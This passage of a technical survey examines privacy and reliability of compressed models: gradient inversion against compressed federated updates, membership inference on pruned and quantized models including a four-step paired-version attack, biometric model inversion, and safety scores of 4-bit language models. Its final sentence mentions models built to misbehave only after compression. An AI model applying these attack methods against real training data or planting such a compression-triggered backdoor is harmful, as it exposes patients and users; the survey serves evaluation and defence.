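The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. TV(x′) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search away from noisy images, and λ sets its weight.

Larger batches make the search harder because their gradients mix many images together. According to Gong and colleagues, attacks of this kind are usually limited to batches of fewer than 64 images. But the limit depends on the network. *SPEAR++* (2025) exploits the structure of linear layers followed by ReLU, a common activation function, and handles batches ten times as large as those the attack it builds on could handle.

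### Top-K, PowerSGD and error feedback

Top-K compression keeps the K entries of a gradient with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2, the gradient (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, −0.6) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.6), and the machine sends the two remaining values and their positions. The machine can also quantize the gradient, in the extreme case by sending only the sign of each entry.

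PowerSGD compresses gradients by low-rank factorization. A layer with a 512 × 512 weight matrix has a gradient of 262,144 numbers. At rank 1, PowerSGD replaces it with one column and one row of 512 numbers each, 1,024 in total. Every row of the reconstructed matrix is then a multiple of the same row, so a lot of detail is lost. At rank 50, the machine sends 51,200 numbers, about a fifth of the original.

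Discarding the same small entries in every round could stop the model from learning properly. Error feedback prevents this by saving what a machine did not send and adding it to the next update. *Compression Boosts Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2020) writes the procedure as

p_t = η × g_t + e_(t−1), Δ_t = compressed p_t, e_t = p_t − Δ_t,

where g_t is the gradient in round t, η is the learning rate, Δ_t is the update that the server applies and e_t is the saved remainder.

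In the Top-K example, with η = 1, the machine saves (0, −0.4, 0.1, 0) after the first round. If the next gradient is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2), the sum is (0.3, −0.8, 0.2, −0.2), and the machine sends 0.3 and −0.8. The server has now received the −0.4 that was held back, added to a newer −0.4. Over a whole run, the updates add up to the sum of the full gradients minus the final remainder, so error feedback only delays most of the information.

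### Evidence that compression protects

Li and co-authors tested both methods in *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (2024). They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on three image datasets and tried to reconstruct training images from the gradients. For a fair comparison, they set Top-K to compress about as much as each PowerSGD rank. They scored the reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score about 0.

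On CIFAR-10, similarity fell from 0.345 without compression to 0.134 with PowerSGD at rank 50 and 0.004 at rank 1. On MNIST, the set of handwritten digits, rank 50 helped much less. Similarity was still 0.613, compared with 0.869 without compression.

Compression, by contrast, barely changed the success of membership inference, except that strong Top-K compression clearly reduced it on CIFAR-100. This is probably because membership inference depends on how closely the model fits its training records, and developers design compression to produce much the same model with less traffic. A hospital that compresses its updates might stop the server's operator from rebuilding a patient's photograph, but an insurer could still test whether it was in the training data.

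The reconstruction tests used only ten images per setting, which is enough to show a fall from 0.345 to 0.004 but too few to compare similar settings or find the most exposed images. The attack was also fairly poor on CIFAR-10 without any compression, so compression had little room to make it worse.

A more serious problem is that the attack, as Li and co-authors describe it, compares a compressed gradient with an uncompressed dummy gradient. Suppose the true image produces (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, −0.6) and the server receives (0.9, 0, 0, −0.6). The cosine similarity between these is 0.93, so even a perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0.07, and some wrong image may have a lower loss. An attacker who also applies Top-K to the dummy gradient gets a loss of zero for the true image.

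Even against attacks with no such adjustment, the amount of compression needed varies by dataset, so a setting that protects one may not protect another. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023) cites a study in which pruning gradients helped only when it removed more than 40% of the entries for MNIST, 50% for CIFAR-10 and 80% for LFW, a set of face photographs.

### Attacks that allow for compression

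An attacker can usually find out how a machine compressed its gradient. *CENSOR* (2025) points out that the share of non-zero entries reveals how many Top-K kept, and the zeros show which entries are missing. *SVDefense* (Luo, Yau and Song, 2025) used this against a defence that sets the smallest 90% of entries to zero, pruning the dummy gradients at the same positions and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. On MNIST, the quality of the reconstructions rose from 12.9 to 36.1 decibels, which means the squared error fell by a factor of about 200.

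Pruning still gave some protection against the adapted attack on CIFAR-10, where reconstruction quality was 19.3 decibels, compared with 23.9 for full gradients. On handwritten letters it gave hardly any (35.8 compared with 36.9).

*Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that reduces the number of unknowns by searching for a small version of each image, with 3,072 values instead of 49,152. It then enlarges that version and cleans it up with a network trained on public photographs. The attack reconstructed recognisable images from batches of 16 when clients sent 3-bit gradients or dropped 95% of the entries. When clients sent only the signs of the gradient entries, the main objects were still visible. The clean-up network may have invented some of the fine detail, but an attacker may not need that detail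 to tell what a photograph shows.

In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a network to reconstruct images from gradients. The attacker takes images similar to the private ones, computes their gradients in the current model, compresses those gradients as the clients do, and trains the network on the pairs of compressed gradients and images. The table gives the mean squared error for single CIFAR-10 images, so lower numbers mean better reconstructions. LeNet has about 15,000 weights and ResNet20 about 270,000.

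| What the client sends | LeNet, best older attack | LeNet, trained network | ResNet20, best older attack | ResNet20, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Signs only | 0.091 | 0.014 | 0.099 | 0.013 |
| Largest 1% of entries | 0.043 | 0.029 | 0.171 | 0.023 |

Compression made little difference against the trained network for ResNet20, and sending only signs made the reconstructions slightly better. But an evaluator who used only the older attacks would conclude that compression protects both models. The trained-network attack also worked on text. It recovered 62% of the tokens from the uncompressed gradients of BERT, a language model with 86 million trainable weights in this experiment, and 59% when the client sent only 1% of the gradient entries.

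An operator who owns thousands of retina photographs could still want the photograph of one particular patient. Luo and colleagues' objection, that someone who already has similar data has little reason to attack, is therefore less convincing for medical records. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 5,000 similar images were nearly as useful to the attacker as 50,000.

Low-rank compression has protected data better so far. SVDefense, Luo and colleagues' method, sends a low-rank version of each layer's gradient, as PowerSGD does, but adjusts the rank to each client and preserves large gradients more carefully. On CIFAR-10, it limited reconstruction quality to 12.5 decibels against the usual search and 14.3 against a trained network like Wu and colleagues'. Luo and colleagues attribute this to low-rank truncation changing every entry, which leaves the attacker no unchanged entries to work from. However,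 an attacker could truncate the dummy gradients to the same rank, the direct counterpart of the attack on pruning. Until someone tries this on PowerSGD, the similarity of 0.004 at rank 1 is evidence of protection only against an attacker who has not adapted.

These experiments also don't settle the effect of error feedback. Luo and colleagues ran their main tests in the first round of training, when a client has no saved remainder to add. In later rounds, the remainder could help an attacker who combines several updates, because it contains entries that the client held back earlier. It could also hinder the attacker by mixing gradients from different batches and model versions. An evaluator would have to record a client's updates over many rounds to find out.

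### How realistic the attacks are

Many of the strongest results come from conditions that favour the attacker. Luo and colleagues' main tests used one image per batch and one training step per update, and Wu and colleagues used at most four images. In *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021), Huang, Gupta and colleagues had already found that some attacks became much weaker without their strong assumptions, and that combining several defences could stop the best attacks of the time with little loss of accuracy.

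A malicious server can overcome the limit on batch size by choosing weights that make the clients' gradients easier to invert. Gong and colleagues' attack, ARES, does this without changing the network's design. It sets the biases of one layer so that different images activate different neurons, uses division to recover the layer's input, and then reconstructs the images from that input. The last step works because a few coefficients can describe most natural images. ARES still reconstructed ImageNet pictures from batches of 32 when clients quantized or sparsified their gradients, although the reconstructions got worse as clients sent less. Gong and colleagues tested only four-layer networks.

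*Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that each client run a statistical check on the model weights before training to detect tampering by the server. It argues that, with such checks, malicious servers are not a serious threat to practical systems. The check would not detect a server that follows the protocol but tries to infer training data from the updates it receives.

Some clients are also more exposed than others. Luo and colleagues found that reconstructions were better when one or a few classes dominated a client's data. In the retina project, a specialist clinic that sees mostly one disease could therefore be at greater risk than a general hospital. An evaluator should report results for each client as well as the average.

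### Compression combined with noise

Adding enough noise for differential privacy is a more dependable protection. A client that adds the noise first can compress afterwards without weakening the guarantee. Choosing the largest entries first and adding noise only to their values gives weaker protection, because the choice depends on the data. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* warns that a scheme of this kind does not give individual records a differential privacy guarantee in the final model.

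Compression can make the noise less harmful. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d entries has a total squared size of about dσ². If the client sends only k entries, chosen at random, the total falls to about kσ², but the client also loses the useful signal in the other entries. *On the Interaction Between Differential Privacy and Gradient Compression in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that compression sometimes recovered part of the accuracy that smaller models had lost to noise, but that more compression tended to lower accuracy when there was no noise.

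Adding a little noise to the gradients is not enough to protect the training data. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) studies vision transformers that clients fine-tune through small low-rank matrices, so they share far fewer numbers than the full gradient. Its attack still worked under mild noise, but strong noise noticeably degraded the recovered images. Yue and colleagues could still see some structure in their recovered images when the noise had a hundred times the power of the gradient, a level that severely reduced the model's accuracy.

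### Privacy with malicious machines

The server also has to protect the model from its clients, since a malicious hospital could send false updates. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proves that defending against such clients while keeping the data private from the server unavoidably reduces accuracy.

They consider n machines with m records each. Up to f of the machines, fewer than half, may send anything they like, and nobody knows which ones they are. The server follows the protocol but is curious, so everything an honest machine sends must satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for each of its records. The honest machines' data may differ, but the average squared distance between their gradients and the mean honest gradient is at most G². The error is the gap between the final model's loss on the honest machines'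 data and the lowest possible loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Allouah and colleagues showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error below

d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²,

where d is the number of weights.

| Term | Where the error comes from | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| d / (ε²nm²) | The noise added for privacy | Far more records |
| (f/n) × 1 / (ε²m²) | False updates that the noise helps to hide | No malicious machines, or far more records |
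| (f/n) × G² | False updates that pass for real differences between machines | No malicious machines, or identical data everywhere |

The middle term is the extra error from combining privacy and robustness. Noise scatters the honest updates, so a malicious machine can send a more harmful update without standing out. This term is f/d times the privacy term. With one malicious hospital and a million weights, it is a millionth as large, so in principle the extra error is small.

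Keeping it that small is harder in practice. For common ways of combining updates, such as taking the median of each entry, the known guarantees have an additional factor of d in the middle term. Allouah and colleagues avoid this with a rule that examines every group of n − f machines, picks the group whose updates vary least in their most variable direction, and averages that group's updates. The number of groups to examine grows quickly, from five with five hospitals and one suspected attacker to about 17 trillion with 100 machines and ten attackers.

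The proof also covers simpler problems than training a neural network. Allouah and colleagues derived the lower bound for estimating an average, and their algorithm matches it, up to a logarithmic factor, for losses with a single well-defined minimum. The full bound holds only when ε is very small, below about 0.03 for five hospitals with 12,000 images each, although the middle term alone needs only ε below 1. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026) extends the analysis to performance on new data and again finds a term reflecting the tension between privacy and robustness.

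The conflict between privacy and robustness depends on the machines not trusting the server with their data. Allouah and colleagues cite earlier work showing that privacy and robustness help each other when the machines trust the server and only the published model has to be private. DP-SGD's resistance to small backdoors fits that case, because one trusted developer adds the noise.

Allouah and colleagues' bound does not account for compression. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025), which deals with malicious machines, accounts for it through the ratio d/k, where d is the number of entries in the full gradient and k is the number each machine sends. The proof requires a learning rate of at most k/d divided by a constant, so sending 1% of the entries lowers the maximum rate to a hundredth of its value without compression. A lower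 rate usually means more rounds of training, which use up some of the saved bandwidth.

*Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering* (2024) adds error feedback and uses momentum, a running average of past gradients, to reduce the random variation that could mask a false update. *TernaryVote* (2024) combines compression, differential privacy and resistance to malicious machines. Each machine sends one of three values for every weight, with some randomness for privacy, and the server takes a majority vote, so no machine can have more influence on a weight than any other. The method does not include error feedback, which the paper leaves to future work.

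## Does a compressed model leak less about its training data?

A moderately compressed model, for example one stored at 8 or 4 bits, usually leaks about as much as the original. Extreme compression can greatly reduce the leak, but it often makes the model much less accurate. An attacker who can query both the original and the compressed version may learn far more than from either alone.

### Pruning and retraining

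In 2020, Wang and co-authors proposed pruning as a defence in *Against Membership Inference Attack: Pruning Is All You Need*. The idea is plausible because a network with fewer weights has less room to memorize individual records. But pruning is usually followed by retraining, during which the network can memorize them again.

In *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*, Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) measured how much pruned networks leak before and after retraining. They pruned small classifiers of clothing images, shopping records and location check-ins by setting every weight below a chosen size to zero. The more weights they removed, the less accurate a membership attack became, but test accuracy fell too. When they retrained the pruned networks, the attack became more accurate than it had been against the unpruned ones. The attack became less accurate again only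 when they pruned so heavily that retraining could not restore test accuracy.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that the retrained network packs the same information into fewer weights. Alternatively, the extra training alone may have increased memorization. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to train the unpruned network for the same extra time.

*Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning* (Yuan and Zhang, 2022) presents SAMIA, an attack on pruned models. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, removing 70% of the weights and fine-tuning the rest widened the confidence gap, which is the model's average confidence in the correct label on training records minus its average on new records. Pruning also widened the gap in sensitivity, which is how much the model's confidence changes when the attacker adds a little random noise to the image. Both gaps varied from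 class to class, so SAMIA gives a neural network the correct label along with the confidence and sensitivity, which lets it account for differences between classes. SAMIA needs access only to the pruned model, and it worked even when the attacker did not know the pruning method.

Li, Gao and colleagues tested retraining more directly in *CompLeak* (USENIX Security Symposium, 2026). They removed 80% of the weights of a CIFAR-10 classifier and fine-tuned it on part of its training data. When they reused 90% of the data, a standard attack was 59.2% accurate at telling the reused records from records the model had never been trained on, and 57.2% accurate for the other training records. When they reused only 10%, the figures were 61.8% and 56.6%. A hospital that saves time by fine-tuning on a few hundred of its most informative photographs would therefore expose the patients in them more than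 the other patients in its training data.

However, retraining does not always raise the leak above its original level. Li and colleagues also pruned a VGG16 image classifier trained on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on all the training data. They attacked it with RMIA, which is related to LiRA but needs less compute, and which compares the model's confidence on the target record with its confidence on other records. At a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, RMIA found 3.4% of the members in the original model, 3.4% after 60% pruning and 2.3% after 90% pruning. Test accuracy fell only from 74.1% to 73.2%.

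The networks, the amount of pruning or the attack may explain why the two results differ. Duddu and colleagues used a single confidence threshold for all records and reported average accuracy, which is a poor measure of the risk to the most exposed people. Neither result supports relying on pruning as a defence. With 90% of the weights removed, RMIA still found about two thirds as many members as before pruning.

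### Two studies of quantization

Duddu and colleagues preferred quantization to pruning and used it in its most extreme form, where every weight and activation (a value that one layer passes to the next) outside the first and last layers is either −1 or +1. For AlexNet, an image classifier, this reduced the accuracy of their membership attack from 60.4% to 51.4%, close to guessing, but also reduced test accuracy from 80.3% to 66.8%. Their training method, GECKO, then recovers some test accuracy by distillation from a full-precision teacher. For another classifier, VGG13, distillation raised test accuracy from 74.6% to 81.6%, but also raised the attack's accuracy from 52.7% to 55.0%.

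Two later studies tested less extreme settings and seem to disagree. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Bits for Privacy*, conclude that low precision can greatly reduce leakage, with a modest loss of accuracy on easier datasets. Fu, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, conclude that quantization should not count as a privacy protection at all. Their experiments differ in several ways.

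| | Zhang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized parts | Weights | Weights and activations |
| Precision | 4, 2 and 1.58 bits | 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits |
| Methods | Three, all post-training | Three post-training, three that quantize during training |
| Attacks | LiRA with 64 shadow models, in two versions | Eight, including RMIA and two white-box attacks |
| Privacy measure | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Attack accuracy, and TPR at 1% FPR |
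| Utility measure | Accuracy on test data | Accuracy on training data |

At a precision of 1.58 bits, each weight can take only three values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58). Zhang and colleagues reached this precision with AdaRound, which rounds each weight up or down so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. For a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the true-positive rate fell from 37.65% at full precision to 21.96% at 2 bits and 0.31% at 1.58 bits. Test accuracy fell from 70.2% at full precision to 62.4% at 1.58 bits.

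The two studies broadly agree at 4 bits. Zhang and colleagues found that 4-bit models leaked about as much as the full-precision model, and on CIFAR-10 the AdaRound model leaked slightly more (7.90% versus 7.76%). Fu and colleagues also applied AdaRound to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered RMIA's accuracy from 87.1% to 82.6% and its TPR at 1% FPR from 51.8% to 44.3%. PACT, which learns its quantization scales during training, left the TPR almost unchanged at 50.7%.

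There were exceptions even at 4 bits. BSQ, which gives different layers different precision, cut RMIA's TPR to 18.4% on the same task. For MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, quantization brought most attacks on one dataset close to random guessing. Fu and colleagues compared the models' uncertainty on members and non-members to find out why. After quantization, ResNet-18's uncertainty still differed clearly between the two groups, while MobileNetV2's became more similar. A developer therefore can't judge how much a model leaks from the number of bits alone.

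The studies diverge at 2 bits. Most of Fu and colleagues' attacks did little better than guessing, but some of the models were useless. On CIFAR-100, two of the methods produced models with about 1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues' best 2-bit models lost less than one percentage point of test accuracy on all three of their datasets.

Activations are the most likely reason. At 2 bits, an activation can take only four values, so every layer passes on a very coarse signal. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, left the activations at full precision. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) estimates how much information a palmprint classifier's predictions carry about the input image. Quantizing only the weights to 4 bits lowered the estimate from 3.77 units to 3.25, and quantizing the activations as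 well lowered it to 2.66. These results show how much more quantizing activations can disturb a model's output, though they do not measure membership leakage. Zhang and colleagues also gave each channel of a layer its own rounding step, which limits the rounding error that one large weight can cause.

Fu and colleagues define utility as the share of the training data that the model classifies correctly, which partly measures memorization. Suppose a model gets 100% of its training photographs right and 70% of new ones, and a compressed version gets 80% and 70%. Both are equally accurate on new patients, but by this definition the compressed version has lost 20 points of utility. The models with 1% accuracy are probably still useless, since a classifier that fails on its own training data is unlikely to do better on new data. But the definition makes Fu and colleagues' comparisons between milder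 settings, such as different defences at 4 bits, hard to interpret.

Zhang and colleagues' largest reductions also need checking, because in their comparison of network designs they describe quantizing the model under attack but not the 64 shadow models. If the shadow models stayed at full precision, LiRA compared a 1.58-bit model with full-precision ones, and that mismatch alone could make the attack fail. An attacker who knows the precision would quantize the shadow models too. The results also depended heavily on which version of the attack was used. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, the version of LiRA that uses only shadow models trained without the target record found almost no members at 2 bits, while the full version found 9.8% with AdaRound and 13.1% with OBC, a method that rounds weights one at a time.

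Leakage at very low precision also varied between runs. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 1.58-bit experiment 100 times with BRECQ, a method that adjusts several layers together. On CIFAR-100 the models fell into two clusters, one of which leaked much more and was more accurate. A developer could therefore audit a model from the safer cluster and later release one from the other.

Developers can choose a setting between these extremes by keeping the last layer at 8 bits. On TinyImageNet, AdaRound at 1.58 bits lowered accuracy by 26 points, and this change reduced the drop to 5.6 points. The TPR rose, but the models were still more accurate and leaked less than those with every layer at 2 bits.

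### An attacker with two versions

The hospitals in the retina project might install the compressed model in cameras and offer the original on a website. Many organisations publish several versions in this way. Li and colleagues give the example of a public image model available at its original size and with 25%, 37% and 56% of its weights pruned. They considered three kinds of access:

- one model, original or compressed
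- the original and one compressed version
- several compressed versions, with or without the original

An attacker with access to both the original and compressed models can measure how compression changed the output for each record. Suppose the original model gives two photographs the same confidence, 90%, while the compressed model gives 75% for one and 89% for the other. If compression usually changes the outputs more for training records, the first photograph is more likely to have been in the training data, although the original model's confidence scores alone would not distinguish the two.

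1. Train a shadow model on similar data and compress it in the same way as the target.
2. Run members and non-members of the shadow model's training set through both versions, and save the full list of class probabilities from each.
3. Join the two lists for each record, and train a classifier to tell members from non-members.
4. Query both versions of the target model with a new record, and give the joined list to the classifier.

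The attacker needs similar data, the network's design, the compression settings and the full class probabilities. The table gives the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate for VGG16 on Mini-ImageNet. In weight clustering, the developer sorts a layer's weights into a few groups and replaces each weight with its group's average.

| Compression | Compressed model alone (RMIA) | Original and compressed together |
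|---|---|---|
| 60% pruned | 3.4% | 39.0% |
| 90% pruned | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| 8 bits, with retraining | 3.2% | 81.0% |
| 16 weight clusters | 3.2% | 67.2% |
| 4 weight clusters | 3.1% | 28.5% |

RMIA identified 3.4% of the members using the original model alone, so adding the 8-bit version multiplied the attacker's success by more than 20. An evaluator who tested each version separately would have found nothing unusual.

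Li and colleagues' best-known figure is a 27-percentage-point gain in attack accuracy, from 52.9% to 79.9%, when the attacker combines the original model with a 90%-pruned version. The 52.9% comes from a weak attack that uses only the uncertainty of the pruned model's output. RMIA was 64.6% accurate against the pruned model and 66.9% against the original, so the gain over the best attack on a single model is 13 points.

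To check that compression caused the gain, the researchers replaced the compressed version with ordinary copies of the model, trained with different settings and random seeds. The paired attack was then at most 72.7% accurate, compared with 91.1% for the 8-bit version. Having a second model therefore doesn't fully explain the gain, but the retraining might, because all the compressed versions in the table had further training on the private data, while the copies were trained from scratch. The mildest forms of quantization and clustering also produced the largest leaks, which would be surprising if the lost precision were responsible. A better control would be the original model after the same extra training, without compression.

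Tests on language models also suggest that retraining causes the extra leakage. Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to classify film reviews, then quantized them to 8 bits without retraining. For BERT, the best attack using both the original and quantized models was 78.8% accurate, compared with 83.7% for the best attack on the original alone. For GPT-2, the figures were 76.7% and 79.6%. The attack gained nothing from the quantized model, but this doesn't mean that releasing it improved privacy, since an attacker could have ignored it. The test was not ideal, because quantization had badly damaged BERT's accuracy.

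There is a theoretical reason to expect this difference. Anyone who has the original weights can round them, so they learn nothing new about the training data from a rounded copy, provided the developer did not use that data to choose the rounding. Retraining runs another computation on the private records, so a retrained version can reveal something new. For the same reason, a differential privacy guarantee still holds after rounding but not after retraining without privacy protection.

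The attack became even stronger with more versions. An attacker with the original and four pruned versions reached a TPR of 61.3%, and one with the original and eight compressed versions (four pruned, three clustered and one quantized) reached 95.7%.

Most of this advantage disappeared without the original. The eight compressed versions together gave a TPR of 8.8%, and the four pruned versions gave 2.6%. RMIA achieved a higher TPR, 3.4%, with the 60%-pruned model alone, although the combined attack had higher average accuracy. Publishing only compressed versions is therefore much safer than publishing them with the original, at least against this attack.

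Li and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the compressed model on separate data, quantizing without retraining, or returning only the model's answer without probabilities. They did not test fine-tuning on separate data. To support returning only the answer, they combined the two versions using RMIA, which uses only the confidence in the correct class. Its accuracy was 67.1%, compared with 84.2% for the attack that uses every probability. DP-SGD with a small amount of noise also lowered the accuracy of the paired attack on another classifier from 86.5% to 73.4%, and more noise lowered it to 71.6%.

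### Recovering faces, palms and irises

Besides membership, a model can leak a person's likeness, which an attacker recovers through model inversion. Liu and Zhu tested whether post-training quantization of weights and activations prevents this attack on classifiers that recognise people by their faces, palmprints or irises. They counted an attack as successful only if both the target model and a separately trained classifier identified the recovered image as the right person.

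They used attacks that need only the model's answers. Attacks that follow the model's gradients failed on 8-bit models because rounding blocks the gradient. The same effect, called gradient masking, misled evaluators of adversarial defences, so the failure of these attacks is poor evidence that the models are private.

For the palmprint classifier, a ResNet-50, the results did not improve steadily as precision fell.

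| Precision | Accuracy | Success of an attack using confidences | Success of an attack using only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 99.0% | 54% | 20% |
| 8 bits | 98.0% | 40% | 30% |
| 6 bits | 98.0% | 28% | 18% |
| 4 bits | 60.1% | 32% | 20% |

Going from 6 bits to 4 made the model much less accurate without making it safer. These percentages cover only 50 people, so each person accounts for two percentage points and small differences may be chance. The fall from 54% to 28% represents 13 people, so it is less likely to be chance.

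The effect also depended on the kind of image. At 4 bits, the confidence attack's success rate on faces fell only from 57.9% to 53.6%, and the classifier lost about 5 points of accuracy. On irises, the attack's success rate fell from 90.7% to 34.0%, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 95.2% to 21.3%. Liu and Zhu suggest that classifiers of palms and irises depend on fine texture, which makes them more sensitive to rounding. Retinal photographs also contain fine detail, so results for faces might not apply well to the hospitals' software.

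Liu and Zhu then adjusted the rounding to recover accuracy while discouraging the model from separating people more sharply than it needed to. On palms, a 4-bit model reached 96.6% accuracy, and the confidence attack succeeded 26% of the time. On irises, the same treatment restored accuracy to 92.7%, but the attack's success rate returned to 86.7%. The terms added for privacy contributed little to the palm result. In a separate comparison, the attack's success rate was 28% when accuracy was recovered without them and 24% with them, a difference of two people.

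### Quantized code models

Membership attacks already work poorly against large language models. In *How Quantization Impacts Privacy Risk on LLMs for Code?*, Haque, Yang and colleagues (2025) quantized code-completion models. The family they studied most closely had models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested four attacks on 1,000 code samples from the training data and 1,000 from outside it. They measured each attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing scores 50%.

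The reported reduction in privacy risk from 8-bit quantization is statistically significant but very small. In a typical case, the AUC fell from 64.91% to 64.80%, which would make no practical difference to anyone whose code was in the training data. At 4 bits, the largest fall in this family was from 67.11% to 60.39%, in an attack that compares the model's loss with that of a reference model. The attack that was strongest in most settings compares the loss with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. Its AUC fell by only about 1% on average at 4 bits, while the models' code-completion scores fell by about 3%.

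Haque and colleagues did not report a TPR at a low FPR, so their results could miss a few badly exposed samples. The starting AUC of around 65% may also overstate memorization, because their benchmark removes outside samples that are too similar to the training data. This filtering can itself make the remaining outside samples differ from the training data.

Compression can also let a developer run a larger model in less memory. A 4-bit model with 410 million parameters took up 377 megabytes, over 40% less than the 649 megabytes of a full-precision model with 160 million. Their code-completion scores were nearly the same (42.41 and 42.49), and so was their measured leakage, based on the AUC of the strongest attack (67.40% and 67.44%).

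## Does compression make a model less robust or less reliable?

Compression often makes a model less reliable, even when its average accuracy hardly changes. Rounding weights to four bits usually does less harm than removing half of them, but recent tests have found that four-bit rounding can also make models less safe and less fair. Some compressed language models seem to resist attacks better than the originals, mostly because of how researchers measured robustness.

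### Image classifiers

Pruning and quantization change a classifier's weights, which moves the boundaries between its classes. This can raise or lower robust accuracy, so an evaluator has to measure it again on the compressed model. PGD can make the compressed model look more robust than it is, because rounding can block the gradient, as it did for Liu and Zhu's inversion attacks. The evaluator should therefore adapt the attack to the rounding, or test the compressed model on adversarial images built on the full-precision original.

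Robustness proofs also need to be redone after compression. In the earlier example, a gap of 0.7 between the top two scores and a Lipschitz constant of 1 gave a safe distance of about 0.5. If rounding can shift each score by up to 0.1, on that image and on its neighbours, the gap may shrink by 0.2, to 0.5. The guaranteed safe distance then falls to 0.5 / 1.41, or about 0.35.

Even on unaltered images, pruning can do harm that average accuracy doesn't show. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) identified the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree most. These images were harder than others for both people and models, and pruning reduced accuracy most on infrequent kinds of image. Suppose the hospitals test their retina software on 1,000 photographs, 20 of which show a rare disease. If pruning reduces the number of these 20 that the model recognises from 18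 to 8 and changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, while detection of the disease falls from 90% to 40%.

Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, pruned up to 95% of the weights of medical image classifiers. They tested four pruning methods on two network designs and two datasets with many rare conditions. How well pruning preserved the explanations that accompany the predictions depended mainly on the method, and methods that used gradients to choose which weights to remove did better under heavy pruning. A clinic whose doctors rely on these explanations would therefore have a reason to prefer one method over another, even if both were equally accurate.

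### Language models at four bits

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), the first broad study of compressed language models, tested three models and five compression methods on eight dimensions of trustworthiness. Models quantized to 4 bits stayed about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization sometimes improved ethics and fairness. Removing half of the weights or quantizing to 3 bits significantly reduced trustworthiness, and ordinary task performance did not reveal the damage. Quantized models also scored higher on trustworthiness than pruned ones in *LLMCBench* (2024).

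Later work supports the preference for quantization but weakens the claim that 4-bit models are as trustworthy as the originals. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested seven methods, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. It reports each compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's, so 100 means no change. In the table, GPTQ and AWQ both round weights to 4 bits. GPTQ corrects for rounding errors as it goes, and AWQ protects the weights that matter most. Wanda removes the half of the weights that matter least, judged by using the model's typical inputs.

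| Method and model | Knowledge | Safety | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, Llama | 99.9 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 92.2 | 97.2 |
| GPTQ, Qwen | 99.1 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 93.8 | 102.9 |
| AWQ, Llama | 99.8 | 98.0 | 67.5 | 96.1 | 98.9 |
| AWQ, Qwen | 99.0 | 93.1 | 102.6 | 102.4 | 101.6 |
| Wanda, Llama | 83.7 | 100.7 | 85.0 | 94.7 | 84.3 |
| Wanda, Qwen | 90.4 | 76.7 | 58.2 | 107.9 | 96.6 |

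With GPTQ, both models kept at least 99% of their knowledge score but lost 13% to 16% of their safety score. AWQ reduced Llama's fairness score by a third but didn't reduce Qwen's. Pruning with Wanda left Llama's safety score intact but reduced Qwen's by almost a quarter. A developer can't assume a method that worked on one model will work on another.

The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), refusal of harmful requests, and willingness to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous. A lower score could therefore mean that the model has become too compliant or too cautious. The robustness score covers noisy text and unfamiliar data, so it is closer to a measure of reliability than of resistance to attacks.

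Across 17 combinations of method and model, von Rad and colleagues found that truthfulness, robustness and ethics correlated strongly with ordinary performance (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90). The correlations for safety (−0.04), privacy (0.33) and fairness (0.36) were not statistically significant. In a sample this small, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate link between performance and privacy or fairness remains possible. Performance did not predict safety in this sample. A model can also be built to misbehave only after compression, so test results from before compression cannot be assumed to hold afterwards.

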